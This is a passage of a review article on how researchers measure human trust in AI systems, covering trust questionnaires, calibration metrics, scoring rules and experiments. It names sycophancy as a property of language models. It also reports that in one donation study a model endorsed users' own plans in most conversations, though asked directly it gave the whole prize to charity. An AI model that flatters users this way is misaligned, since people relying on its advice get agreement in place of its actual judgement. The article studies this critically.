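# Testing How AI Systems Affect Human Trust: Measures, Experimental Designs and Their Validity

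## What would a test of trust in an AI system have to measure?

Researchers in psychology, engineering and computer science study trust in AI systems. They examine people's attitudes towards machines whose output is hard to check, and what people do with that output. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces this research to the 1980s, when computers began to advise people on decisions and early studies found users accepting advice that was clearly wrong or irrelevant.

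People can trust a machine too much or too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground, while operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who made the same mistake as the crew with a large language model, the type of system behind today's chatbots, and filed a court brief with six non-existent case citations. A test of trust has to distinguish both kinds of error from the ordinary case, in which a person rightly follows a machine.

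### Trust, reliance and accuracy

In what is still one of the most cited definitions, Lee and See describe trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter to an experimenter, because a participant who can easily check every answer, or who loses nothing if an answer is wrong, has little need to trust the system.

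Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Accuracy is how often the system is right, which a researcher can measure without asking users.

Lee and See separated attitude from behaviour using a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. People's beliefs about a system influence their attitude towards it, their attitude influences what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. In this chain, trust is the attitude and reliance is the action. Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on other factors, such as lack of time, the effort of setting the system up, or people's confidence in their own skill.

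A test of trust has to measure what people think of an AI system, as well as whether they use it. A driver in a strange city may think poorly of her navigation app because it sent her down a closed road yesterday, but still follow it because she has no map and a train to catch. Her colleague may think the same app is excellent but never open it because he knows his way to work. A researcher who only counted followed directions would wrongly conclude that the driver trusts the app more than her colleague does. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the more serious example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but might still base a sentence on it because there is no alternative or to hand over some of the responsibility.

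Experiments have found the same gap. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its performance but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural study, not yet peer reviewed, whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements about as much after advice from either. The paper also cites much research in which people say they trust a system but do not use it. Trust ratings and counts of followed advice therefore cannot replace each other, and experiments are needed to find out whether questionnaires predict behaviour at all.

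Some definitions obscure the difference between trust and reliance. Wickens, writing about pilots in 1995, defined trust as the extent to which the pilot believes, and behaves as if, the automation will do its job. Researchers who use this definition cannot find trust without reliance, because it includes reliance as part of trust.

### High trust and excessive trust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's accuracy. Lee and See draw it as the diagonal of a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust exceeds the system's capability above the diagonal and falls short of it below, so a high level of trust is excessive only if it lies above the diagonal.

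It is hard to tell whether people's trust matches a system's accuracy when the two are measured in different units. A researcher can't subtract a trust rating of six out of seven from an accuracy of 85%, for example. One solution is to ask people what percentage of the system's answers they expect to be right, which can be compared directly with its accuracy. Researchers also disagree about what counts as appropriate trust, and Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition in the literature.

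For single answers, researchers use the term "reliance" instead. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. It depends on discrimination, the user's ability to tell the two apart.

Calibration and discrimination need separate measurements, as a hypothetical example shows. A system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and three people decide which answers to accept.

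| Policy | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted (overreliance) | Correct, rejected (underreliance) | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts nine in ten at random (average result) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Accepts only the correct answers | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The random accepter and the perfect judge both accept 90 answers, and both might say they expect the system to be right 90% of the time. Their trust is equally well calibrated, though only the perfect judge can discriminate between right and wrong answers. The person who accepts everything overrelies ten times but still handles 90 answers appropriately, compared with 82 for the random accepter. If she cannot spot errors, rejecting everything would serve her better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

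High trust in an accurate system can thus be sensible even though it guarantees some mistakes. Lee and See accept this, and mention the view that an operator who checks a machine only occasionally may be striking the best balance between the effort of checking and the chance of failure. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They also report a 1993 experiment in which, under one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, against a comparison figure of 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say the idea needs more study. This is a single unexpected finding, but it is a reason not to treat a high score as a fault.

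A system's accuracy also varies by task, so people's trust in it can be warranted for one use and excessive for another. Ibrahim and colleagues see this as a particular danger with language models, because their versatility can create the illusion that they are competent at everything. Everett and colleagues would replace the question "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?"

### Which property changes trust, and compared with what?

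To test whether AI makes people too trusting, an experiment has to specify a property of the system, an outcome and an alternative for comparison. The property might be the system's accuracy, the errors users see or its manner. Ibrahim and colleagues list human-like language, expressions of certainty and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user already believes) as aspects of manner. The alternative might be the same system with only that property changed, a human adviser, a web search or no help at all, and the answer can differ with each.

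A clear example is a 2000 experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See recount. Participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could delegate to an automatic controller. Others believed they were delegating to another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump, so only the participants' belief about who controlled it varied. Trust fell quickly in both conditions when performance declined, but it was more strongly related to the decision to delegate when participants thought they were delegating to a machine.

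Comparing the users of two commercial chatbots gives weak evidence of how either one affects trust, because the products differ in accuracy, tone and brand all at once, and the users chose them. Trust can also affect use. Lee and See note that people who distrust a system use it less and so see less of what it can do, which gives their trust little chance to grow. We would therefore expect use and trust to be correlated whichever came first.

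Random assignment places participants with a version of the system by chance instead of letting them choose, so age, expertise and prior opinions of AI even out on average between the groups. Suppose two large groups receive the same 40 answers, including the same errors, but one group reads them in confident wording and the other in hedged wording. If the groups then differ in trust by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference.

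That is a between-person comparison, with different people in each condition. In a within-person comparison, every participant uses both versions, which removes the differences between people and usually allows a smaller sample. The drawback is that the first version affects how participants respond to the second. Lee and See cite evidence that automation which performs poorly at first earns less trust and reliance even after it improves, and that trust holds up better when good performance comes first. Researchers normally randomise the order, but because this effect is asymmetric, the two orders may not cancel out, and it is prudent to analyse each participant's first condition separately.

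Random assignment can show that a property of an AI system changed trust. To decide whether the change was for the better, researchers also need ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of both the AI and the participant. Some use questions with settled answers, and others plant errors by deliberately writing wrong outputs. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that there is often no clear benchmark of correctness when people consult language models about life choices, creative work or ethics. Researchers can still measure trust and reliance in those cases, but they have no ground truth for judging whether either is excessive.

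It also helps to know the unaided baseline, which is how people do on the same cases without the AI. Someone who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have been misled by it or may have been wrong already. Eckhardt and colleagues explain that some researchers therefore count reliance only where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. This requires a judge-advisor design, in which the participant answers, receives advice and then answers again. Researchers score these answers with different formulas, which produce different results.

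### Whether the measure works

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, either across its own items or when the same people take it again. Lee and See report both kinds of reliability for Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, a questionnaire about trust in other people: an internal consistency of 0.76, and a correlation of 0.56 between two sittings seven months apart, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The second figure presumably reflects both real changes in people's trust and measurement noise, but the correlation alone cannot separate the two. Studies that measure trust in an AI system before and after it makes an error have the same problem if they lack a comparison group.

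A measure is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. In the trust game, from experimental economics, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return, and the researcher treats the amount sent as a sign of trust. Several teams have used an AI as the second player. Everett and colleagues caution that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. A player might send a large sum simply because a machine has no use for money. If the player did so every time, the results would be perfectly repeatable but would not measure trust.

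Researchers use the same word for findings when they ask whether a result holds beyond the study that produced it. For AI, they also need to ask whether it holds over time, since participants in older experiments dealt with systems very unlike current language models.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers think the phrase "trust in AI" is a mistake because trust is a relationship between persons. They hold that someone who trusts counts on the other's good will or sense of commitment and can feel betrayed. Since a machine has neither good will nor commitments, people can only rely on it. Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* argues the point from everyday experience. Expecting a car not to break down does nothing to keep it running, and YouTube's recommendations do not improve because a viewer trusts them. Lee and See partly agree. They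 write that automation has no intentions of its own and is not aware of the user's trust as another person would be, although it does embody its designers' intentions.

One reply is to drop good will from the definition and treat trust as relying on something without questioning it, as people do with an alarm clock. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2024) questions whether this definition works for chatbots. People can stop thinking about an alarm clock because they have every reason to expect it to do only what they set it to do, but a chatbot is not predictable in that way.

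Everett and colleagues argue instead that, even if the philosophers are right about what trust is, whether people treat AI systems as things that can be trusted is a separate question, and the evidence suggests that they do. In a preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This finding is weaker than it looks because, as *Keep Trusting* points out, everyday speech uses trust and reliance almost interchangeably, so a person can properly claim to trust a bathroom scale. Participants may have been distinguishing things that perform a function for people from things that don't, such as the moon, without thinking about good will.

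The dispute is still open. *Caveat usor* (2023) calls the two camps trust enthusiasts and trust sceptics and finds each partly right. Ferrario (2025) calls it somewhat disheartening that the discussion continues.

The sceptics' objection matters for questionnaires but not for counts of accepted and rejected answers, which require no theory of trust. Everett and colleagues note that one widely used scale combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single measure. A researcher can compare answers to the first statement with the system's accuracy, but has no comparable way to check answers to the second. If the sceptics are right, the correct score on the second is the lowest one for every existing system. Calibration therefore makes sense only for the part of trust that concerns performance, and a study that adds the two parts together cannot show whether its participants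 trusted too much. Comparisons with human advisers need similar care, because a high rating for a doctor may include a belief in her good will that a high rating for a diagnostic program leaves out.

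## Do trust questionnaires measure trust, and do they predict behaviour?

Researchers usually measure trust in an AI system with a questionnaire. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject do so. Many teams take a questionnaire from research on automation or on trust between people and change a word or two to fit AI. Most do not report whether the altered version still works.

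There is fairly good evidence that trust questionnaires measure an attitude. It is much less certain whether that attitude predicts what people do, and the answer depends heavily on how researchers compare the two.

### The twelve-statement scale

The most common questionnaire in this research is a scale of trust in automation that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that its actions will do harm.

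Jian and colleagues found an almost perfect negative correlation between trust and distrust (−0.95 to −0.96) and concluded that they were opposite ends of one scale. Researchers who follow them reverse the five distrust answers, so that a 7 becomes a 1 and a 6 becomes a 2, and then average all 12 answers into one trust score. Others leave the distrust answers unreversed and report separate averages for trust and distrust. Both practices are common, so two papers can use the same questionnaire and report numbers that mean different things.

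Scharowski and colleagues tested which practice suits AI. They showed 1,485 US residents two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, in which one system performed well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered basic questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "AI" in place of "system".

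| Video | Mean trust (1–7) | Mean distrust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, apparent failure to slow down | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The scale detected the difference. Trust in the bad chatbot was about two standard deviations lower than trust in the good one, a very large effect. Internal consistency was also high, at 0.94 for the trust statements and 0.88 for the distrust statements.

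This was an easy test, however. Almost any question about trust would distinguish a chatbot that knows the colour of the sky from one that doesn't, and each participant saw a good system and a bad one in quick succession, which encourages contrast. Researchers often want to detect subtler differences, such as between a system that is right 85% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time, and these videos don't show whether the scale could do that. The good chatbot made no errors but averaged only 4.57 out of 7. The rating alone doesn't show whether this was too little trust or sensible caution after a handful of easy answers.

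The researchers tested whether trust and distrust are one thing by using factor analysis, a method for finding how many underlying quantities are needed to explain the correlations among people's answers. If they were opposite ends of one dimension, a single quantity would be enough, and anyone who strongly agreed that the AI was dependable would disagree just as strongly that it was deceptive.

A model with one quantity fitted the answers poorly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.157, and the researchers wanted a value below 0.06. Separating trust from distrust lowered the RMSEA to 0.103, which is still too high, although the two-part model met the paper's thresholds on two other measures of fit. We can be fairly confident that two quantities describe the answers better than one, but less confident that two describe them well.

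The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, noticeably weaker than the correlation Jian and colleagues found. Much of this correlation comes from mixing good and bad systems, because videos of bad systems lowered trust and raised distrust. The means and standard deviations in the paper imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

### What a single score hides

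Suppose a newcomer who has never used a chatbot rates all 12 statements 2, because she has no grounds for either trust or suspicion. Her distrust answers become 6s when reversed, so her overall score is 44 divided by 12, or 3.67. A second person, who uses the chatbot every day, trusts it to write verse but has caught it inventing references. He gives each trust statement a 5, four of the distrust statements a 6 and the last one a 7, which also produces an overall score of 3.67.

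The newcomer needs experience of the system, while the daily user may already have the right attitude. Scharowski and colleagues argue that it is best to have both high trust and high distrust in a general-purpose chatbot, provided that people attach each to the right tasks. A single score also makes changes hard to interpret. If the score falls after the system makes a mistake, the researcher cannot tell whether people have lost confidence, become suspicious or both.

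The wording of the statements could also explain the two quantities. All the trust statements are positive and all the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread negative statements or skim past them. This alone can make one attitude look like two, as other researchers have found with questionnaires on usability and website design. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that psychologists have independent theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust.

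They also cite correlations with people's feelings. Positive feelings correlated with trust at 0.41 but with distrust at only −0.17, whereas negative feelings correlated with distrust at 0.46 and with trust at −0.32. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the correlations in each pair should be about the same size. This is suggestive, but some people tend to give high ratings to every statement, which would also strengthen the positive correlations and weaken the negative ones. A better test would include negatively worded statements about trust and positively worded statements about distrust.

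Researchers can report separate average scores for trust and distrust without waiting for that test. Readers who later decide that the two are the same thing can combine the averages, but they couldn't recover them from a single published total.

### A shorter scale and a longer one

The Jian scale's twelve statements are a lot to answer after every case in a long experiment. In 2025, McGrath and colleagues published a three-item version, the S-TIAS. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of questionnaires and tests for people who use generative AI, reports that scores on both versions predict people's intention to rely on a system.

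This evidence is useful, but intention comes one step before action in the chain that Lee and See describe. The trust score and the stated intention are also both self-reported, and someone who has just said she trusts a system is likely to say she would use it, if only to be consistent.

Research on AI literacy shows that self-reports can diverge widely from performance. Verí pooled three studies that asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI and then tested them, and found a correlation of 0.055 between ratings and test scores (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies come from one research programme and measure knowledge, not trust, so the figure doesn't apply directly to trust questionnaires. It is still a reason to check questionnaires against other kinds of measures.

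Other researchers think the Jian scale leaves too much out. People now chat with AI systems about their worries as well as their work, and Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, designed a scale to cover both. They started with 72 statements from existing scales and interviews, and gave them to 1,546 people in China and the United States. They cut the list to 22 and tested it on another 1,426 people. The final scale, called HAITS, has four parts:

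- Competence trust has six statements, such as "The AI is reliable".
- Affective trust has six, such as "AI is my close friend".
- Benevolence and integrity has five, including one about being able to confide in the AI.
- Perceived risk has five, several of which closely resemble the distrust statements in the Jian scale.

The four-part structure fitted the second sample well. It held only partly across the two countries, because Chinese and American respondents with the same underlying trust tended to answer some statements differently, so simply comparing the two countries' average scores could be misleading.

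Sun and colleagues checked the scale mainly against other things people said about themselves. Trust scores correlated with how important respondents said generative AI was in their lives (0.59), how often they said they used it (0.44) and how addicted they felt (0.38). The researchers did not observe anyone accept or reject an AI's answer. The correlation with addiction suggests that a high trust score isn't necessarily a good sign.

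The scale scores competence separately from affective trust, an improvement that matters for calibration. If a user comes to regard a chatbot as a friend, her affective trust score rises without making it look as if she expects better answers.

### Do people who report more trust rely more?

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 review by Patton and Wickens of studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. Across people, the two were only weakly correlated. In experiments that varied the system's accuracy, trust ratings rose with accuracy about twice as fast as dependence did. Jones and colleagues found that ratings shifted while reliance did not change.

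Low correlations across people have several possible causes, and only some of them mean that trust has little effect. People use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may express the same attitude as another's 6. Factors other than trust, such as workload, also affect reliance. Measurement error lowers the observed correlation too, which in the standard formula equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 but a count of followed advice over a few cases has a reliability of only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 will be observed as about 0.34. The measure of behaviour may be less reliable than the questionnaire, though researchers tend to worry about the questionnaire.

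Small samples make the problem worse. In a US Army study of 17 aviators, neither trait trust (a general tendency to trust machines) nor state trust (trust in a particular system at the time) predicted whether they used the automation. Aviators are better participants for this question than volunteers from survey websites, but 17 are too few to answer it. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and the study would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about one time in five. The result is therefore compatible with either no relationship or one large enough to matter.

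*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, found a clearer link between trust scores and behaviour. In it, 208 people used an AI fact-checking system that gave the correct verdict on half of the eight claims they saw. For each claim, they could use the AI's verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. At the end they filled in a ten-statement trust questionnaire. People with higher trust scores had used the AI's verdict more often (a correlation of 0.425), so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in use.

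This figure needs careful interpretation because participants rated their trust after the task, which leaves the causal order unclear. Someone who looked at the evidence and found the AI wrong would have rejected more of its verdicts and then given it a lower rating, without trust having influenced any decision. The questionnaire also contains statements such as "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me". These measure willingness to use the system, so they are bound to correlate with use to some extent.

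The third reason is that the paper's results are inconsistent. It reports a positive correlation between trust and use of the AI for the whole sample, but negative correlations for each of the three experimental groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Since average trust was nearly the same in every group, these numbers can't all be right. The weighted average of the group correlations is −0.29, which is also the paper's figure for the correlation between trust and use of the underlying evidence, so the group figures may belong to that correlation instead. The positive figure agrees with the rest of the analysis and is probably correct, but it needs confirmation.

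### Ratings from one moment to the next

Asking about trust before each decision ensures that the rating precedes the behaviour it is meant to predict. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants worked through 30 problems in a row. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed conditions from written symptoms. The experiment used a judge-advisor design, and the AI gave its confidence with each answer. After each final answer, participants learned the correct one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem, leaving out cases where the person and the AI already agreed.

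The higher the trust rating, the more often people switched to the AI's answer on the next problem. The correlations ranged from 0.796 to 0.949 across three versions of the experiment. To calculate them, the researchers pooled all the decisions, found the share of switches at each trust rating and correlated those shares with the ratings. This averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so the results aren't directly comparable with the much lower correlations in studies that compare people.

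Suppose, for example, that people give every rating from 0 to 10 equally often, and that the share of decisions in which they switch rises in a straight line from 30% at a rating of 0 to 50% at a rating of 10. The correlation between the eleven ratings and the eleven shares is 1, but the correlation between the rating and whether a person switches on a given problem is only about 0.13, because even at the highest rating people switch in only half of their decisions.

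Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These differences are substantial, but only 20 doctors took part in that version. We would expect this pattern if trust affects how readily people accept advice but doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

Even this design can't show that trust caused the switching. The pooled decisions mix changes within each doctor with differences between doctors, so some of the pattern may come from doctors who were both more trusting and more willing to defer throughout. A doctor who had just got several diagnoses wrong might also start to defer to the AI because she doubted herself. Analysing each doctor's ratings against their own average would deal with only the first problem. Asking about self-confidence separately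 would help with the second.

### More trust but the same donations

Besides comparing people who differ in trust or tracking changes in trust over time, researchers can create a large difference in trust between two groups and see whether their behaviour also differs. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did this with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant and some received no advice. The researchers told everyone truthfully what kind of advisor they had. Of the 572 participants, about 423 made a donation decision and the rest served as advisors.

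People rated the language model 5.64 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale and the human advisors 4.35, a large difference (0.92 standard deviations). The questionnaire covered whether the advisor was honest, competent and loyal, and whether it consistently gave its best answer. Participants also found the model more rational and more convincing.

Their donations hardly differed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On average, people gave £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. In the cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, the difference in trust was in the opposite direction, but behaviour again hardly differed.

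The experiment doesn't show that trust makes no difference to behaviour, because the model and the human advisors gave much the same advice. When they suggested an amount, the model's average was £36.70 and the human average was £35.90. With advice this similar, people who follow one advisor closely and people who follow the other loosely may make similar choices.

We can see this with a simple model in which a person moves part of the way from her own plan to the advisor's suggestion. Suppose she plans to give £26 and the advisor suggests £36. If she moves 30% of the way, she gives £29. If she trusts the advisor more and moves 60% of the way, she gives £32. Doubling the influence of the advice changes her donation by just £3, but the comparison between the two groups of advised participants has a margin of error of more than £5 either way. The researchers again found no significant difference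 when they adjusted for people's initial plans, which makes the comparison more precise.

The advice often matched what the person already planned to do, so trust in the advisor could make no difference to what they gave. The model explicitly or implicitly endorsed the person's plan in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% of conversations with a human advisor. If someone plans to give £26 and the advisor says that sounds fine, they will give £26 whether they trust the advisor completely or ignore it. Participants' initial plans were a very strong predictor of what they finally gave.

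The model's agreeableness seems to have come from the conversation itself. When the researchers asked it directly to make the donation decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with people who wanted to keep some of the money, it suggested donating far less. An advisor that kept recommending £97 would have tested much better whether people follow the advice they say they trust.

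The average donation could also stay the same even if the model changed many people's minds, because some might give more and others less. Participants did say that the model had changed their minds slightly more than human advisors had. Among those who talked to the model, though, ratings of its trustworthiness correlated at only 0.17 with how much they said its advice had changed their minds. The correlation was 0.42 for human advisors, but the difference could be due to chance once we allow for the many comparisons in the paper.

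The cause of the gap in trust is also unclear. The human advisers were strangers from a survey website who wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the model wrote 525 and was more likely to give facts about the charity. Participants may have given higher ratings for effort and information, in which case an experienced charity adviser might have been rated as highly as the model. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed it, but the main results were the same when the researchers looked at those people alone.

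A better experiment would vary the advice as well as the advisor. The researchers could randomly assign each advisor, human or machine, to argue for either £10 or £80, and measure how far people moved towards that amount. If trust affects behaviour, people should move further towards the suggestion of the advisor they trust more, whichever amount it recommends. This still would not show whether they trusted it too much, because there is no correct amount to give to charity.

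### Measuring trust without asking

Questionnaires depend on people reporting their own attitudes, so some researchers look for signs of trust in behaviour or in the body. One option is the trust game, also known as the investment game, which people played with an AI in a 2025 study of humanlike design. In a typical version, the first player starts with £10 and can send some of it to the second player, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. If the first player sends £6, the second receives £18. The first player then ends up with £13 if the second returns half, or £4 if the second returns nothing.

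The game has real stakes and doesn't depend on how people use rating scales. The experimenter can also program the AI to return a fixed share of the money, so that people's expectations can be compared with a correct answer, which most questionnaires lack. A player who cares only about her own winnings should send money if she expects to get back more than a third of the tripled sum. If the AI always returns a quarter, anyone who sends money because she expects half is trusting it too much.

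The amount sent is still hard to interpret on its own. It reflects how much risk a player is willing to take, what she expects to get back, and what she believes a machine would want with money. Researchers can separate some of these by asking players what they expect the AI to return, or by having them place a similar bet on a lottery with the same odds. If people send the AI as much as they would stake on the lottery, the game has measured their appetite for risk. The game cannot measure trust in the accuracy of an AI's answers, because a chatbot that always shares money fairly could still be wrong about medicine.

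Eye tracking is based on the assumption that people who trust an automated system look less often at the information they would need to check it. Researchers can record this continuously without interrupting the task. However, a review found that only about half of the papers on eye tracking and trust reported any link between the two. Counting papers is a crude way to judge a method, since a small study can easily miss a real link and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find nothing. Even so, the results are too mixed for researchers to track gaze instead of asking people about their trust.

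The fact-checking experiment shows one reason why such links might be unreliable. Warren and colleagues recorded a similar sign of checking, whether people opened the two documents behind each of the AI's verdicts. Among participants who saw no real explanation of the verdict, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw a written explanation. Average trust scores did not differ significantly between these groups. People seem to have checked less because the explanation already told them some of what they wanted to know. A researcher who treated checking as a direct measure of trust would have wrongly concluded that the explanations increased trust in the system.

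Measures of the brain and body are also hard to interpret. Scharowski and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which trust was associated with areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust with areas tied to intense emotion and fear of loss. These findings fit the view that trust and distrust are separate, but researchers can't infer a person's attitude from a scan, because people fear loss for many reasons. A participant worried about her bonus could show the same activity as one suspicious of the AI.

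Srinivasan and Thomason wanted AI systems to adjust their advice to users' trust, which would be much easier if the systems could infer trust from behaviour instead of asking. They tested several methods, including machine learning, that used only the record of each person's interactions with the AI. None identified moments of low and high trust accurately enough to be useful, and the researchers continued to ask people to rate their trust after every problem.

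## How well do people know when an AI answer is right?

Researchers can compare people's probability estimates directly with an AI system's accuracy, which they cannot do with trust ratings. In the simplest design, people read the system's answers one at a time and estimate how likely each one is to be right, from 0% to 100%. The researcher then compares each estimate with whether the answer was right.

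Some research on trust doesn't compare people's trust with the system's ability. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. They excluded, for example, studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but had no information on the system's ability.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants gave probabilities for two possible answers before and after talking with a language model. The first estimates provide an unaided baseline, which studies that ask only after the conversation lack.

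### Calibration and discrimination as numbers

Suppose Ana rates 100 of an AI's answers and uses only two estimates.

| Ana's estimate | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 10 points |

Her average estimate is 75%, but the AI is right only 60% of the time, so she is overconfident in it. To calculate her calibration error, we take the gap between estimate and accuracy in each row and average the gaps, giving more weight to rows with more answers. Both rows here have the same number of answers, so the error is (0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 2, or 0.15.

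Calibration error ignores the direction of each gap between estimate and accuracy. If someone gives half of the answers an 80% chance of being right and the other half a 40% chance, and 60% of each half are right, their average estimate matches the AI's accuracy, but their calibration error is 0.20.

Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Ana's 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher estimate in 875 pairs, and the two are tied in 1,150. Her AUC is therefore (875 + 575) ÷ 2,400, or about 0.60.

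Ben gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, and 60% of the answers are right. His calibration error is zero, but his AUC is 0.5, so his estimates don't help him decide which answers to check.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Ana scores 0.255 and Ben scores 0.240. Ben does better even though he cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, because Ana's overconfidence adds 0.025 to her score and her discrimination subtracts only 0.010. If she lowered her estimates to 70% and 50%, she would score 0.230. A study that reports only the Brier score can therefore hide how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is the ability that matters most to someone looking for errors.

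Measuring calibration error also takes a lot of data. If a participant rates 40 answers and spreads them evenly over ten levels of probability, each level has only four answers. Someone whose 70% estimates are exactly right would still show an average gap of about 0.19 between the estimate and the share of correct answers at that level, just by chance. Researchers can pool everyone's estimates to reduce this noise, but pooling hides differences between people. If one person's 80% answers are right 95% of the time and another's 65% of the time, together they can look perfectly calibrated.

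### Paying people for honest estimates

Participants who receive a flat fee have little reason to think hard about their confidence ratings. Researchers can pay for accurate ratings instead, but some payment rules reward participants for exaggerating their confidence.

Suppose a participant believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the researcher pays her £1 minus the gap between her estimate and the outcome. If she states 70%, she earns 58p on average. If she states 100%, she earns 70p on average, so the payment encourages her to overstate her belief.

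Squaring the gap solves this problem. She can now expect 79p for stating 70% and still 70p for stating 100%. In general, if she believes the probability is *q* and states *r*, her expected loss is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)². She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when she states what she believes. A payment rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The calculation assumes that she wants to maximise her average winnings. A cautious person might move her estimate towards 50% to avoid a large loss. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used a method from Danz and colleagues that avoids this problem by offering a single fixed prize. A computer draws a random percentage. If the draw is below the probability the participant stated, she wins the prize when the answer is right. Otherwise, she enters a lottery in which the draw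 is her chance of winning. Someone who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right should prefer to bet on it when the draw is 60% and to take the lottery when the draw is 80%. By stating 70%, she gets the option she prefers in each case. Participants in that study judged their own answers, but the same method would work for an AI's.

### What people think language models know

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, but users normally see only its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of how likely the answers were to be right. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025, but the models it tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are now old.

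In the two main experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions from multiple-choice exams or trivia quizzes, along with a model's answer and explanation for each. Participants received a flat fee, with no reported bonus for accurate estimates.

In the table below, "usual" means that participants read the model's ordinary explanations. "Matched" means that the wording reflected the model's own probability.

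| Model | Calibration error: model | People, usual | People, matched | AUC: model | People, usual | People, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
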